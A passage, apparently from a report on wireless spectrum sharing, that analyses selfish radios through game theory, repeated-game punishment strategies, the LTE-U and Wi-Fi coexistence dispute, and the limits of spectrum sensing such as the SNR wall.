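Even at an exponent of 6, the networks transmit more than four times as densely as they should and lose about half their potential data rate. The main benefit of an exponent above 4 is that the loss stops growing as the networks become more crowded. Below 4, the price of anarchy rises without bound. At an exponent of 3, it is about 2.5 when each network has 8 links in the circle and about 5 when each has 32.

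Simulations that counted interference from every transmitter gave the same pattern. One network had 400 transmitters and the other 200. Over 500 rounds, each network tried a slightly higher and a slightly lower probability of transmitting and kept whichever gave the better rate. At an exponent of 2.5, both ended up transmitting all the time. At 3.5, only one did, and at 4.5 both transmitted only part of the time.

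A second set of simulations used a more realistic protocol, in which a transmitter stays silent if it would cause too much interference to a receiver with higher priority. Each network set its own interference threshold. Both networks then held back at an exponent of 3.5 as well as at 4.5. Listening before transmitting may therefore make restraint worthwhile in more cases than the theory predicts, though this evidence comes from one layout and three exponents.

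### Choosing a channel

Selfish radios do much better when their only choice is which channel to use. *Database-assisted Distributed Spectrum Sharing* (Chen and Huang, 2013) studies access points, which are the base stations of small wireless networks. Each access point checks a database for empty television channels at its location, picks one, and transmits at a fixed power. Its payoff is the data rate at the edge of its coverage area.

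Chen and Huang prove that this is a potential game. In such a game, one number for the whole system, the potential, rises whenever a player makes a move that improves its own payoff. There are finitely many ways to assign the channels, so the potential can't rise forever. If the access points make such moves one at a time, they must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose three access points, A, B and C, have equal power and start on the same channel, with a second channel free. A and B interfere with each other at a strength of 5, B and C at 3, and A and C at 1, for a total of 9. A moves to the free channel and avoids 6 units of interference, so the total falls to 3. C now suffers 3 units from B but would suffer only 1 from A, so it joins A and the total falls to 1. No access point can then reduce its own interference by switching channels. Each selfish move lowered the total by exactly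 as much as it lowered the mover's own interference. The potential is essentially the negative of this total.

The argument requires any two access points to interfere with each other equally. In the example, A's move spares B exactly as much interference from A as it spares A from B. Chen and Huang ensure this by assuming equal distances in both directions. If interference is unequal, a move that helps one access point could harm the others more than it helps the one that moves. The assumption can fail, as in Etkin and colleagues' example of two Wi-Fi systems, only one of which suffers much interference.

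Chen and Huang also bound how bad an equilibrium can be. At equilibrium, an access point's channel has no more interference than the average of the channels open to it, because otherwise the access point would move to a channel with less. With ten channels and the same background noise on each, an access point therefore receives at most a tenth of the interference it would receive if all the access points shared one channel. In numerical tests, total throughput at the equilibrium the access points reached was less than 8 per cent below the cooperative total, though the worst equilibrium may lose more.

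*Efficient MAC in Cognitive Radio Systems* (Félegyházi, Čagalj and Hubaux, 2009) reaches a similar result for devices with several radios. If four devices have four radios each and there are six channels, selfish devices put two or three radios on each channel. The price of anarchy is exactly 1 if a channel's total data rate stays the same however many radios share it, and close to 1 if crowding causes a few collisions.

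But the same devices can cheat after choosing their channels. Wi-Fi radios avoid collisions by waiting a random time before transmitting, and an owner can reprogram a radio to wait less. Félegyházi and colleagues find only two kinds of equilibrium when the radios meet once. Either one cheater sets its wait to the minimum and takes the whole channel, or several do so and nobody gets any data through. They can remove the incentive to cheat only by adding a punishment, described in the next section.

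The channel game works well because its rules fix each access point's power and limit it to one channel, so it can choose where to transmit but not how much of the band to take. A similar rule would solve the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If each of those links could use only one half of the band, a link that moved into the other's half would see its rate fall from 5.48 to 1.16, so neither would move. But somebody has to enforce the limit, and it would be wasteful where the cross-gain is below 0.022.

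### More links, changing traffic and companies

Even if two links settle into a stable choice of channels, a larger group may not. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, give an example with three links and two channels, one noisier than the other. All three links start on the quieter channel, where they interfere with each other, so they all move to the noisier one. The same thing happens there, so they all move back, and the cycle repeats forever. An equilibrium exists, with two links on the quieter channel and one on the noisier, but the links never reach it because they move simultaneously.

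Taking turns would fix that example but not the second example, in which three links are arranged in a triangle and each receiver picks up one neighbour's signal at twice the strength of its own. The game has a single equilibrium, in which each link puts two-thirds of its power on the quieter channel. Water-filling never reaches it, whether the links move together or in turn, because each move makes the next link change channels.

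Location complicates channel choice too. In the classical version of the game, a player's payoff depends on how many others use the same channel, and selfish moves always reach an equilibrium. Ahmad, Tekin and colleagues (2009), in *Spectrum Sharing as Network Congestion Games*, ask when this remains true if only nearby users interfere, as is normal for radios. Chen and Huang avoid simultaneous moves by having the database number the access points and letting them move in that order. Their radios choose for themselves but still need a little central coordination.

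Grokop and Tse's theory covers only two networks. The final version of *Spectrum Sharing Between Wireless Networks* leaves open what happens with more than two and why links would form a network.

Most of these models also assume that every link always has data to send. Real traffic comes in bursts, which makes spreading look better. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a link whose neighbour is silent gets 9.97 by spreading but only 5.48 by keeping to its half. If the neighbour transmits less than about 59 per cent of the time, two links that always spread would do better on average than two that always split the band. Home networks that are idle most of the day may therefore lose little by behaving selfishly, even when they are close together.

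Assuming that receivers treat interference as noise can be too pessimistic. Leshem and Zehavi recall a theoretical result that very strong interference need not reduce the data rate if the receiver decodes and subtracts it. This result supports Benkler's view that better equipment can replace exclusive rights, but only in extreme cases. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, the interfering path would have to be about 1,000 times as strong as the wanted one.

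The players in these games are devices or networks, but companies usually make the decisions. A manufacturer programs millions of routers, some of which will be neighbours. Suppose neighbours are paired at random, a manufacturer must give all its routers the same program, and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above. A manufacturer with more than about 15 per cent of the market would then give its own customers a better average rate by programming its routers to split the band, whatever its rivals did.

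This strengthens Werbach's argument that manufacturers have a reason to build in restraint, but competition for customers weakens it. If a company with a fifth of the market splits while everyone else competes, its customers average 2.51 instead of 2.32, but its rivals' customers average 3.01. If reviewers compare its products with its rivals', the company may care more about that gap than about the improvement.

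## Whether repeated contact makes radios keep to a sharing rule

Two selfish links that interact only once can lose more than half the data rate they would get by splitting the band. But routers in adjoining flats may share a band for years. If one breaks a sharing rule, the other can respond, and the prospect of that response may be enough to keep both to the rule.

### The threat of permanent punishment

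Etkin and colleagues study this idea using a trigger strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each link keeps to its half of the band as long as both links have always done so. If either link ever transmits in the other's half, both spread their power over the whole band in every later round.

A link that follows this rule gets 5.48 bits per second per hertz in each round. A link that breaks it gets 5.80 for one round and 2.32 in every round after that. With a discount factor of δ, following the rule is at least as good if

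5.48 ≥ (1 − δ) × 5.80 + δ × 2.32

Solving for δ gives a condition that Hoang and colleagues state for trigger strategies in general:

δ ≥ (defecting rate − cooperative rate) / (defecting rate − punishment rate)

In this case the threshold is 0.32 / 3.48, or about 0.09. If δ is the chance that the links will interact for another round, a chance of one in ten is enough to sustain the rule. The threshold is low because a link that breaks the rule gains 0.32 once, while the punishment reduces its payoff by 3.16 in every later round.

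The threat must also be believable. Spreading is the equilibrium of the single encounter, so when its neighbour spreads, a link does best by spreading too and gains nothing by abandoning the punishment. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if its threats remain worth carrying out whatever has happened before.

The threshold rises quickly as interference weakens. The next table keeps the signal-to-noise ratio at 1,000 and changes only the cross-gain.

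| Cross-gain | Both split | One link defects | Both spread | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.48 | 7.04 | 5.06 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 5.48 | 6.71 | 4.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 5.48 | 5.80 | 2.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 1.58 | 0.02 |

A link can do little damage to a distant neighbour, so its threat to retaliate is weak. But distant neighbours also have less need of a sharing rule.

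Punishment need not last forever. In the example with a cross-gain of 0.25, one round of spreading is enough if δ is at least about 0.10. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (Teng, Guo and Honig, 2014) proves a similar result for any number of mobile phone operators. The operators must be patient enough, and the punishment must last long enough that a cheater loses more from it in total than it gains from one round of cheating.

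### Which sharing rules are self-enforcing

Repeated contact can sustain many different sharing rules. Etkin and colleagues prove that links that are patient enough can sustain any achievable set of data rates that gives every link more than it would get if they all spread their power across the band. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

No equilibrium can give a link less than the rate it gets when every link spreads its power evenly. A link can always secure that rate by spreading its own power evenly, because the most damaging interference it can then face is also evenly spread. The trigger strategy therefore already uses the harshest punishment available, and a more elaborate threat would not make a fairer outcome possible.

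This creates a difficulty when one link is much stronger than the other. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak system, the strong one gets 2.53 if both spread and only 2.20 from an equal split, so no threat can hold it to an equal split. It would need about 61.5 per cent of the band to do as well as when both spread. With the rest of the band, repetition can therefore give the weak system about 0.71, which is less than the 0.79 it would get from an equal split but about six times the 0.12 it gets when both spread.

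The weak system can do better if it can cause more harm. Suppose its transmitter is next to the strong system's receiver, so that the cross-gain there is 10, while the cross-gain at the weak system's own receiver is 0.5. If both systems spread, the strong one gets 0.93 and the weak one 0.22. Both would get more from an equal split, so the rule becomes self-enforcing. But if a link's receiver picks up nothing from its neighbour, the neighbour cannot punish it.

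Etkin and colleagues calculate how much such asymmetry can reduce the rates of two links of equal power, taking as the fair goal the rates with the largest sum of logarithms. When the signal is a tenth as strong as the noise, the disadvantaged link loses at most about 5 per cent of its fair rate, because noise limits it more than interference does. When the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, the loss can reach 50 per cent, but only if the interference is very one-sided.

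These results assume that the links know the strength of every path between them. To measure this, each transmitter sends a test signal and the receivers report how strongly it arrives. A receiver might exaggerate the interference it suffers, so the transmitter also sends a message at a rate the receiver could decode only if its report were true. Other checks compare reports of the combined signal from several transmitters, or test whether the reported strengths fit any possible map of the devices. The links punish false reports in the same way as breaches of the sharing rule. The checks work best in a dense network, and the argument covers only cases where one link lies at a time.

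### False alarms

The trigger strategy also requires each link to observe the others' actions correctly. If measurement errors make a link detect a false breach in one round out of ten, permanent punishment will begin after about ten rounds. The links would average about 5.2 with one-round punishments but only 3.9 with ten-round punishments. Etkin and colleagues accept that permanent punishment may be too strict in practice.

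Hoang and colleagues describe more tolerant strategies. A "generous" player leaves some apparent breaches unpunished. A "contrite" player that has broken the rule by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating, which stops one mistake from starting a long exchange of punishments. But tolerance makes it safer to cheat occasionally.

*Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) proposes a different kind of punishment. Secondary users take turns to transmit in an incumbent's band, while a server measures the total interference. If the measurement exceeds a limit, the server broadcasts a distress signal, which is the only information the users receive about each other's behaviour.

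The user that has just transmitted becomes less likely to get the next turn, unless there is a distress signal, in which case that user keeps a high priority and the others wait longer. Transmitting out of turn makes a distress signal more likely, so a user that cheats can expect to lose later turns. A false alarm changes the order of the queue, but it never causes everybody to transmit at once.

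In simulations, this scheme gave a higher average data rate than the best policy of punishing and then forgiving, even when half of the permitted transmissions could set off a false alarm. But it needed a discount factor of about 0.92 to 0.95, far above the 0.09 in the earlier example. It also fails when interference is weak, because a user that transmits out of turn still gets a good data rate.

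The scheme also needs somebody to run the server. The server cannot control the radios, so the rule is still self-enforcing in the strict sense, but the users depend on that outsider to tell them when something has gone wrong.

### Numerous, anonymous and short-lived radios

Cheating becomes more attractive as the number of radios grows. Suppose several operators care only about their data rates and have transmitters in the same place, a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and a limit on power at each frequency, as in the model by Teng and colleagues. They divide the band equally, and a cheat transmits across the whole band. The threat of permanent punishment deters cheating if the discount factor is at least about 0.18 with two operators, 0.63 with ten and 0.95 with a hundred. The minimum rises because an operator with a hundredth of the band has little to lose and can gain a lot by using the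 rest.

Taking turns leads to a similar problem, because each user must value its next turn enough to wait for all the others. The formula Xiao and van der Schaar derive implies a discount factor of at least (N − 1)/N for N users, which is 0.5 for two users and 0.99 for a hundred.

Anonymity matters less if the punishment falls on every radio, since the radios need to detect only that some radio broke the rule. But then a single faulty device can end cooperation for a whole block of flats. Punishing only the radio that broke the rule avoids this, but the others have to identify that radio.

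Hoang and colleagues describe one such punishment, proposed by Čagalj and colleagues, for Wi-Fi devices that cheat by waiting less before they transmit. Every device measures the others' data rates. If one device gets a different rate from the rest, the others treat it as a cheat and jam its packets. This removes the benefit of cheating without ruining the channel for everyone. However, a device could escape its record by changing its identifier, and the others could mistake an honest device with a better connection for a cheat.

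Knowing when contact will end also undermines the threat of punishment. Suppose two links know that they will meet exactly 100 times. Neither can punish the other after the last round, so both compete in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they compete in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hoang and colleagues state the general result that, if the single game has only one equilibrium, players who know which round is last will play that equilibrium in every round.

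Most radios cannot predict which encounter will be their last, which makes cooperation possible again. Even so, a round must be long enough for a neighbouring radio to detect a breach and respond. Teng and colleagues envisage rounds of a few seconds to several minutes. A phone in a passing car may be out of range before the first round ends.

### Lending spectrum and keeping out newcomers

Mobile operators are better suited to self-enforcing rules than phones or home routers. There are few of them, they stay in one place for years, and they can often recognise each other's signals. Teng and colleagues point out that an LTE (4G) base station broadcasts a signal that identifies it.

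A fixed split wastes spectrum when one operator is busy and another is not. Teng and colleagues therefore let two operators report whether their traffic is high or low. The one with low traffic lends some bandwidth to the busy one and gains credit to use later. Each operator can owe only a limited amount.

An operator could falsely report high traffic to borrow more, and its rival could not tell. But the operator would use up credit when extra bandwidth is worth little, and might reach its limit before a busy period. With a suitable amount of lending and enough patience, honesty is the better strategy, whereas a coordinator that divides free spectrum in proportion to reported demand does not discourage exaggeration. If an operator uses more bandwidth than the agreement allows, its rival can see it, and everyone then transmits over the whole band for a period.

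In one simulation with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, lending earned the operators 16 per cent more than a fixed equal split and five times as much as unrestricted competition. Most of the benefit therefore comes from agreeing to split the band at all. Operators may also not want to tell competitors about their traffic. *Repeated Games For Inter-operator Spectrum Sharing* (Singh, 2014) avoids this by having them ask for and grant favours, such as the use of a shared frequency, and count how many they owe.

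Even a well-run agreement can attract too many operators, because the band is free. Teng and colleagues consider operators that must pay for a network before they can enter. In their example, the band is 100 megahertz wide and the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. If n operators all use the whole band, each earns

50 × log₂(1 + 100 / (100 × (n − 1) + 1))

When every operator uses the whole band, each earns about 21 units with four operators and 16 with five. If a network costs 20 units, four operators can therefore deter a fifth by threatening to use the whole band if it enters. They can then share the band equally and earn about 83 units each. If networks cost nothing, operators keep entering until nobody earns anything.

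This equilibrium prevents overcrowding, but it gives the first arrivals something close to an exclusive right, enforced by the threat of interference instead of a licence. The model also leaves out competition for customers, so we can't tell from it whether the fifth operator would have brought lower prices. And the operators may drop the threat if they can negotiate. If the fifth operator built a network anyway, all five would earn 16 by carrying out the punishment, but about 67 by agreeing to share.

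### An incumbent that bluffs

Repeated contact can also make sharing less likely. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith, 2007) considers an incumbent and a newcomer that can enter the incumbent's band repeatedly. The game is Bayesian because the newcomer doesn't know how much it interferes with the incumbent, and revises its beliefs as it observes the incumbent's behaviour.

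An incumbent that suffers little interference will spread its power over the whole band, while one that suffers more would do better to give up half. Using power lowers the newcomer's payoff, so it wants to enter only if the incumbent will share. The incumbent knows the strength of both interfering paths and can exploit the newcomer's ignorance.

With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma, the incumbent gets 5.48 by sharing, 2.32 if both spread and 9.97 if it has the band to itself. Over two rounds, sharing gives it 10.97. If it spreads in the first round, the newcomer may conclude that it will never share and stay away in the second. The incumbent then gets 2.32 + 9.97, or 12.29, so it does better by bluffing than by sharing.

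In a longer game the incumbent may never have to carry out the bluff. Suppose the newcomer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the incumbent truly prefers to spread, and would enter a one-round game if that chance were below 50 per cent. In Adlakha and colleagues' equilibrium, it stays out for the first 97 of 100 rounds, because even an incumbent that prefers to share has a reason to spread early on, to protect its reputation. If the newcomer had known that the incumbent preferred to share, the two would have shared the band in every round.

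Adlakha and colleagues conclude that spectrum sharing needs some regulatory protocol. Their model supports a protocol that reveals how strongly the radios interfere, such as the exchange of measurements that Etkin and colleagues propose. It gives less support to exclusive licences or a central coordinator, because the radios' problem is missing information. The model assumes that the newcomer considers only one visit at a time. A more patient newcomer might accept a few bad rounds to find out whether the incumbent is bluffing.

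### Mobile networks enter the 5 GHz band

*LTE in Unlicensed Spectrum* (Guo, Teng and Honig, 2014) describes the start of a dispute between Wi-Fi and mobile companies over how to share the 5 GHz band. In December 2013, Qualcomm and Ericsson proposed to 3GPP, the consortium that writes mobile network standards, that LTE use the band. The mobile industry was divided. By March 2014, Verizon, China Mobile, T-Mobile and others supported the idea, but Orange led a group, including Vodafone, AT&T and Sprint, that wanted to slow it down.

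Guo and colleagues recommended that the standard include a real mechanism to punish operators that broke the sharing rule. The industry instead developed two versions of the technology with different sharing rules. Jindal, Breslin and Norman, in *An Experimental Evaluation of LTE-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence*, explain that 3GPP worked on Licensed Assisted Access (LAA), while a group that included Verizon, Qualcomm, Ericsson and Samsung developed LTE-U separately. Some countries required devices in the band to listen before transmitting. In countries that did not, such as the United States, LTE-U was a faster route than 3GPP, which could be slow.

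Wi-Fi transmits only when the channel seems clear. LTE-U looked for the least used channel and, if it had to share one, switched on and off on a schedule (duty cycling). This left gaps for Wi-Fi, but an LTE-U transmitter could switch on in the middle of a Wi-Fi transmission.

Wi-Fi was poorly placed to retaliate, because its devices wait when they detect another strong signal, which is the opposite of a trigger strategy. The mobile operators also had less to lose if interference ruined the band. Jindal (2015), writing for Google, noted that this form of LTE always kept a connection in licensed spectrum and let the operator decide which data to send over each band. In the terms of Etkin and colleagues' theorem, the operators had a good fallback, so the threat of interference could do little to restrain them.

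New America's *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan* cites the group's earlier warning to the FCC that mobile carriers had "every incentive" to undermine Wi-Fi and charge customers for data they could otherwise get free. That overstates the case, since carriers such as AT&T also relied on Wi-Fi to take traffic off their own networks. But a carrier that damaged Wi-Fi would have suffered only part of the harm.

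### What the coexistence tests measured

Both sides ran tests and reached opposite conclusions. Google's engineers filed their results with the FCC in June 2015. They had no LTE-U equipment, so they imitated its transmissions with a signal generator, according to RCR Wireless' *LTE-U testing*. eWeek's *Google Says Carriers Shouldn't Use LTE in Unlicensed Spectrum Bands* reports two main problems. Duty cycling worked badly with Wi-Fi, and LTE-U had no effective way to share when the two systems received each other's signals at moderate power.

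CableLabs, the cable industry's research group, found that Wi-Fi lost 70 per cent of its data rate when LTE-U was on half the time, according to Hawn's *CableLabs: LTE-U is not a good neighbor to Wi-Fi*. Two networks sharing fairly might each keep about half their data rate, so Wi-Fi got only about three-fifths of its fair share. This is probably because LTE-U interrupts Wi-Fi transmissions, and Wi-Fi has to resend the damaged packets. CableLabs acknowledged that it had tested only two networks, whereas hundreds of Wi-Fi access points can be within range of each other. Nobody had studied LTE-U's effect across such a range of conditions.

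RCR Wireless' *LTE-U testing* (2015) reports that Verizon told the FCC that LTE-U's results matched or exceeded those of Wi-Fi sharing with Wi-Fi. The mobile side usually judged fairness by comparison with a second Wi-Fi network. In Qualcomm's *Wi-Fi LTE-U Coexistence and the User Experience* (2015), engineers replaced one Wi-Fi access point with an LTE-U transmitter and measured the effect on the remaining Wi-Fi networks. This test is reasonable because a new Wi-Fi network would also have taken some of the capacity.

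In November 2015, Qualcomm (2015) published further results from a test plan it had developed with CableLabs. CIO's *Supporters and opponents of LTE-U both claim victory after collaborative testing* reports that the two organisations ran their tests separately and again reached opposite conclusions. Qualcomm said it had followed CableLabs' guidelines, while CableLabs said it had followed the latest LTE-U specification. Since each result suited the organisation that produced it, neither is strong evidence by itself.

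Tests of LAA, which listens before it transmits, were more encouraging. The chip maker Broadcom found that a Wi-Fi network averaged 34 megabits per second beside LAA and 33 beside another Wi-Fi network. The delay was almost the same, at 43 and 44 milliseconds. Broadcom got these results under strict rules that required LAA to detect Wi-Fi signals as weak as −82 dBm (about 6 trillionths of a watt), wait at least 43 microseconds before transmitting, and use exponential back-off.

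Under exponential back-off, a device picks its random wait from a range that grows with each successive collision. CableLabs found that LTE could still harm Wi-Fi if it listened before transmitting but kept the range fixed. A rule that requires listening must therefore also set how long devices wait. Peha similarly found that devices which all listened first could still cause trouble by transmitting for too long.

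### How listen-before-talk became the standard

3GPP chose listen-before-talk for LAA, which it completed in 2016, partly because of the dispute over sharing spectrum with Wi-Fi. Some countries also required listening, so operators there could not use LTE in unlicensed spectrum without it, and equipment makers wanted products they could sell everywhere. Guo and colleagues report that in 2014 Broadcom called a regional technology bad for everybody and Sony objected to deploying LTE in only some regions.

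The FCC had no such requirement for the band and did not create one. It let Qualcomm and Verizon run limited trials and said in a letter that it hoped the two sides would soon agree on a test plan. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, asked for the power to approve or reject all LTE-U products, according to eWeek's *FCC Okays Limited Testing of LTE-U by Qualcomm, Verizon*.

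The group held its first workshop on the problem in November 2015, and attendees included Google, Broadcom, Qualcomm, Verizon and Ericsson (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2015). Dozens of companies from both sides contributed to the final test plan, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Multi-industry effort completed to ensure fair sharing of spectrum* (2016). New America welcomed the plan but was alarmed by reports of compromises in it.

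On February 22, 2017, the FCC authorised the first LTE-U devices, made by Ericsson and Nokia, as Kelley Drye's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices* reports. Both companies had passed the industry's tests, which the FCC did not require. CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) stresses that FCC certification does not consider whether a device can coexist with others. The agency did not keep the test results in its certification records, according to Microwave Journal's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices, T-Mobile Plans Initial Deployment This Spring*.

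Next TV's *FCC Approves LTE-U Devices* reports that WiFiForward, a coalition that included Google, Microsoft and the cable industry, credited the FCC with encouraging an industry agreement "instead of regulating". But during the negotiations, the companies needed the FCC's permission to run trials and sell equipment. They had reason to fear delay or a formal rule if they failed to agree, so the outcome doesn't show what they would have done without a regulator.

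The case suggests that sharing depended more on repeated dealings between companies than on punishment between radios. The same few companies met in standards bodies, sold equipment to each other's customers and expected to keep doing so. Qualcomm, for instance, belonged to both the Wi-Fi and LTE industries. The radios did not need to detect cheats or retaliate, because the companies settled the main rules before LTE-U was widely used.

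3GPP kept the listening rule in the 5G version for unlicensed bands, which it completed in 2020. By 2026, Wi-Fi and mobile networks were also competing for the upper 6 GHz band in Britain. Mobile operators there wanted high-power networks, so a listening rule would settle only part of the dispute.

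## Whether a radio can tell that a channel is free

Listening before transmitting helped LTE and Wi-Fi share the 5 GHz band, where neither had priority and a missed signal usually meant only a damaged packet. Protecting an incumbent is harder because its receivers may transmit nothing, and a newcomer may have to detect a signal far too weak for the incumbent's own equipment to use.

### The hidden terminal

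A radio may detect no signal at its own antenna and still cause interference at another radio's receiver. Suppose two transmitters are 200 metres apart with a receiver halfway between them, and each signal carries 150 metres. Each transmitter finds the channel silent because the other is out of range. If both transmit, their signals collide at the receiver. Engineers call this the hidden-terminal problem.

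Obstacles cause the same problem over longer distances. Suppose a house 55 kilometres from a 100,000-watt television station receives it through a rooftop antenna. A 0.1-watt radio stands 200 metres from the house at street level, behind a large building that blocks all but a thousandth of the station's signal. The radio has a clear path to the house. If signals fade with the cube of distance, the radio's signal is about 20 times as strong as the station's at the rooftop antenna. In the earlier example based on Nekovee's formula, the station's signal had to be 100 times as strong as the radio's. To protect this viewer by listening, the radio would have to detect a signal a thousand times weaker than the one that reaches the roof.

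Engineers have proposed detecting the television set instead, by the faint power that leaks from its tuner. That would require a detector near every set, and with a radio telescope, a sensing radio has nothing to detect.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A sensing radio compares its measurement with a threshold and treats the channel as occupied if the measurement is higher. A missed detection leads it to transmit on an occupied channel and interfere with the incumbent, while a false alarm keeps it off a channel it could have used safely. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms.

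The radio behind the building needs a threshold a thousand times below the signal at the edge of the station's coverage area. Under the cube law, power falls a thousandfold when distance grows tenfold, so a radio in the open with the same threshold would stay silent up to 600 kilometres from a station with a 60-kilometre coverage radius. In practice the curvature of the Earth would weaken the signal sooner. But in Nekovee's example a one-watt radio needed to stay only 6 kilometres outside the coverage area, so it could transmit in most of the area where it stayed silent without causing harmful interference.

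### The SNR wall

The simplest sensor, an energy detector, measures the total power in a channel and compares it with the power that noise alone would produce. With an exact value for the noise level, it can detect very weak signals by measuring for longer, because random fluctuations average out. Detecting a signal half as strong takes about four times as long. But a receiver's noise changes with temperature and with stray emissions from other equipment, so its estimate of the noise level is never exact.

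Suppose the noise is nominally 1 unit but could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.10. A measurement of 1.10 could mean noise of 1.10 and no signal, or noise of 0.91 and a signal of 0.19. Listening longer can't settle which, because the two cases have the same average. The engineers Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai called this limit the SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. If the true noise can differ from the estimate by a factor of ρ in either direction, an energy detector cannot reliably detect a signal below

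signal / noise = ρ − 1/ρ

An uncertainty of 10 per cent (ρ = 1.1) puts the wall at 0.19, and an uncertainty of one decibel, or about 26 per cent, puts it at 0.47. In 2008 the FCC required radios in the television bands to detect signals of −114 dBm, about four thousandths of a trillionth of a watt. That is about a sixth (0.17) of the thermal noise in a 6-megahertz television channel, which is below the wall of 0.19, so an energy detector would fail even with an uncertainty of 10 per cent.

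Simulations in *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) show the same effect. With 0.5 to 2 decibels of uncertainty about the noise level, an energy detector's false alarms far exceeded the 10 per cent limit, and taking more samples hardly improved its detection rate. The paper's alternative compares the signals at several receivers, which vary together when there is a transmission and independently when there is only noise. It takes the ratio of the strongest to the weakest pattern in the combined data, so the overall noise level cancels out.

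Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, prove that a detector of this kind also has an SNR wall if the noise samples are correlated ("coloured" noise) and the radio doesn't know how strongly. The radio can then mistake the noise for a transmission.

A sensor can detect much weaker signals if it knows what to look for. The American digital television signals of the time included a steady tone, the pilot, at a fixed frequency in each channel. The pilot carries about 7 per cent of the signal's power, but a filter 1 kilohertz wide around it lets through only a six-thousandth of the channel's noise. For a station received at −114 dBm, the pilot is then about 70 times as strong as the remaining thermal noise. McHenry, Steadman and Lofquist (2008), in *Determination of Detection Thresholds to Allow Safe Operation of Television Band "White Space"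 Devices*, used a detector that could find a station at −128 dBm in this way. However, reflections can weaken a single tone for minutes at a time, so McHenry et al. took the highest reading over 2 to 10 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a television station, which broadcasts for most of the day, but not for an incumbent that transmits intermittently.

### Cooperation and shared shadows

Radios in different places can share what they detect, and all stay silent if any of them detects an incumbent. If a building or hill hides the incumbent from each radio 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five radios will all miss it about once in 3,000 cases.

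However, false alarms add up with more radios. If each radio has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, five radios together have a 23 per cent chance of at least one. Cooperation also does not remove the SNR wall. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives a wall for groups of radios with uncertain noise, both when they share yes-or-no decisions and when they combine their measurements.

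The larger weakness is the assumption of independence. If one building hides the incumbent from all five radios in 5 per cent of cases, the group misses it at least that often, however many radios join. Sahai (2010) wrote in the slides for a conference talk, *A few thoughts on "Context Awareness"*, that "correlation uncertainty is deadly". A designer could add a safety margin for a known amount of shared shadowing, but the amount depends on where people put their radios.

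Group sensing also makes approval difficult. The FCC tests a device before sale to confirm that it cannot break the rules. Woyach (2013), in *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio*, points out that a network that senses as a group could never pass such a test. Nobody can prove in a laboratory that its radios will stay silent when one building blocks the licensed user's signal from all of them.

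### How many secondary users a band can hold

Even with perfect sensors, a regulator must still decide how many sensing radios to admit. In *How much spectrum sharing is optimal in cognitive radio networks?*, Srinivasa and Jafar (2008) looked for the number that maximises the total data delivered by licensed and secondary users.

Elkourdi and Simeone, in *Impact of Secondary MAC Cooperation on Spectrum Sharing in Cognitive Radio Networks*, set out the model in detail. Each licensed user has its own channel. Time consists of slots, and every user, licensed or secondary, has data to send in a given slot with probability p. A secondary user with data picks at random among the channels that no licensed user is occupying. In the first version sensing is perfect, but two transmissions on one channel destroy each other. With N secondary users and i idle channels, the average number of successful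 secondary transmissions per slot is

N × p × (1 − p/i)^(N − 1)

The last factor is the chance that none of the other secondary users has data and picks the same channel.

With nine channels and p = 0.1, the licensed users alone fill a tenth of the slots. Adding about 80 secondary users raises the total to about 43 per cent. Beyond that, collisions lose more slots than the extra users fill. Srinivasa and Jafar find that, in general, licensed users should make up a fraction p of all users, here one in ten. A band can therefore hold fewer secondary users when everyone transmits more often. If secondary users can adjust how often they transmit based on how many licensed users are active, the best number of secondary users equals the average number of idle channels, about eight here.

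The second version of the model allows for imperfect sensing. A secondary user detects a licensed transmitter only within a certain radius, and a transmission succeeds if the total interference at its receiver stays below a tolerance I. The sender chooses its data rate in advance to survive that much interference:

rate = log(1 + signal / (1 + I))

where noise is 1 unit. A shorter sensing radius leaves more licensed transmitters undetected, so each added secondary user does more damage and the band can hold fewer. A higher tolerance makes room for more users, but everyone pays for it. With a signal of 15 units, raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 cuts each link's rate from 4 bits per second per hertz to about 2.6, even when nobody interferes. Srinivasa and Jafar used simulations to find the best balance, because this version is too complicated for a simple formula.

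Elkourdi and Simeone added cooperation between secondary users. With perfect sensing, secondary users that coordinate across the whole area can fill every slot if there are enough of them, compared with 43 per cent in the example. Since sensing is already perfect, the waste in the example comes from poor coordination. Several secondary users choose the same idle channel and their transmissions collide, while other idle channels go unused.

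Elkourdi and Simeone address imperfect sensing by having each secondary user broadcast a list of the channels it senses as free, then choose the channel that appears on the most lists. In a second round, the users announce their choices, and those that chose a popular channel transmit less often. Both rounds raised the total and the best number of secondary users. But with only the first round and a tolerance of 2, sharing lists over a moderate distance worked better than sharing them more widely, because widely shared lists kept users off channels that could have tolerated them.

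These results support more autonomy only if secondary users follow the protocol honestly and the regulator values a bit sent by a secondary user as highly as one lost by a licensed user. However, a selfish secondary user could gain by announcing a false choice, and no regulator has promised to weigh the bits equally when the licensed users are television viewers or air traffic controllers.

### The television white spaces

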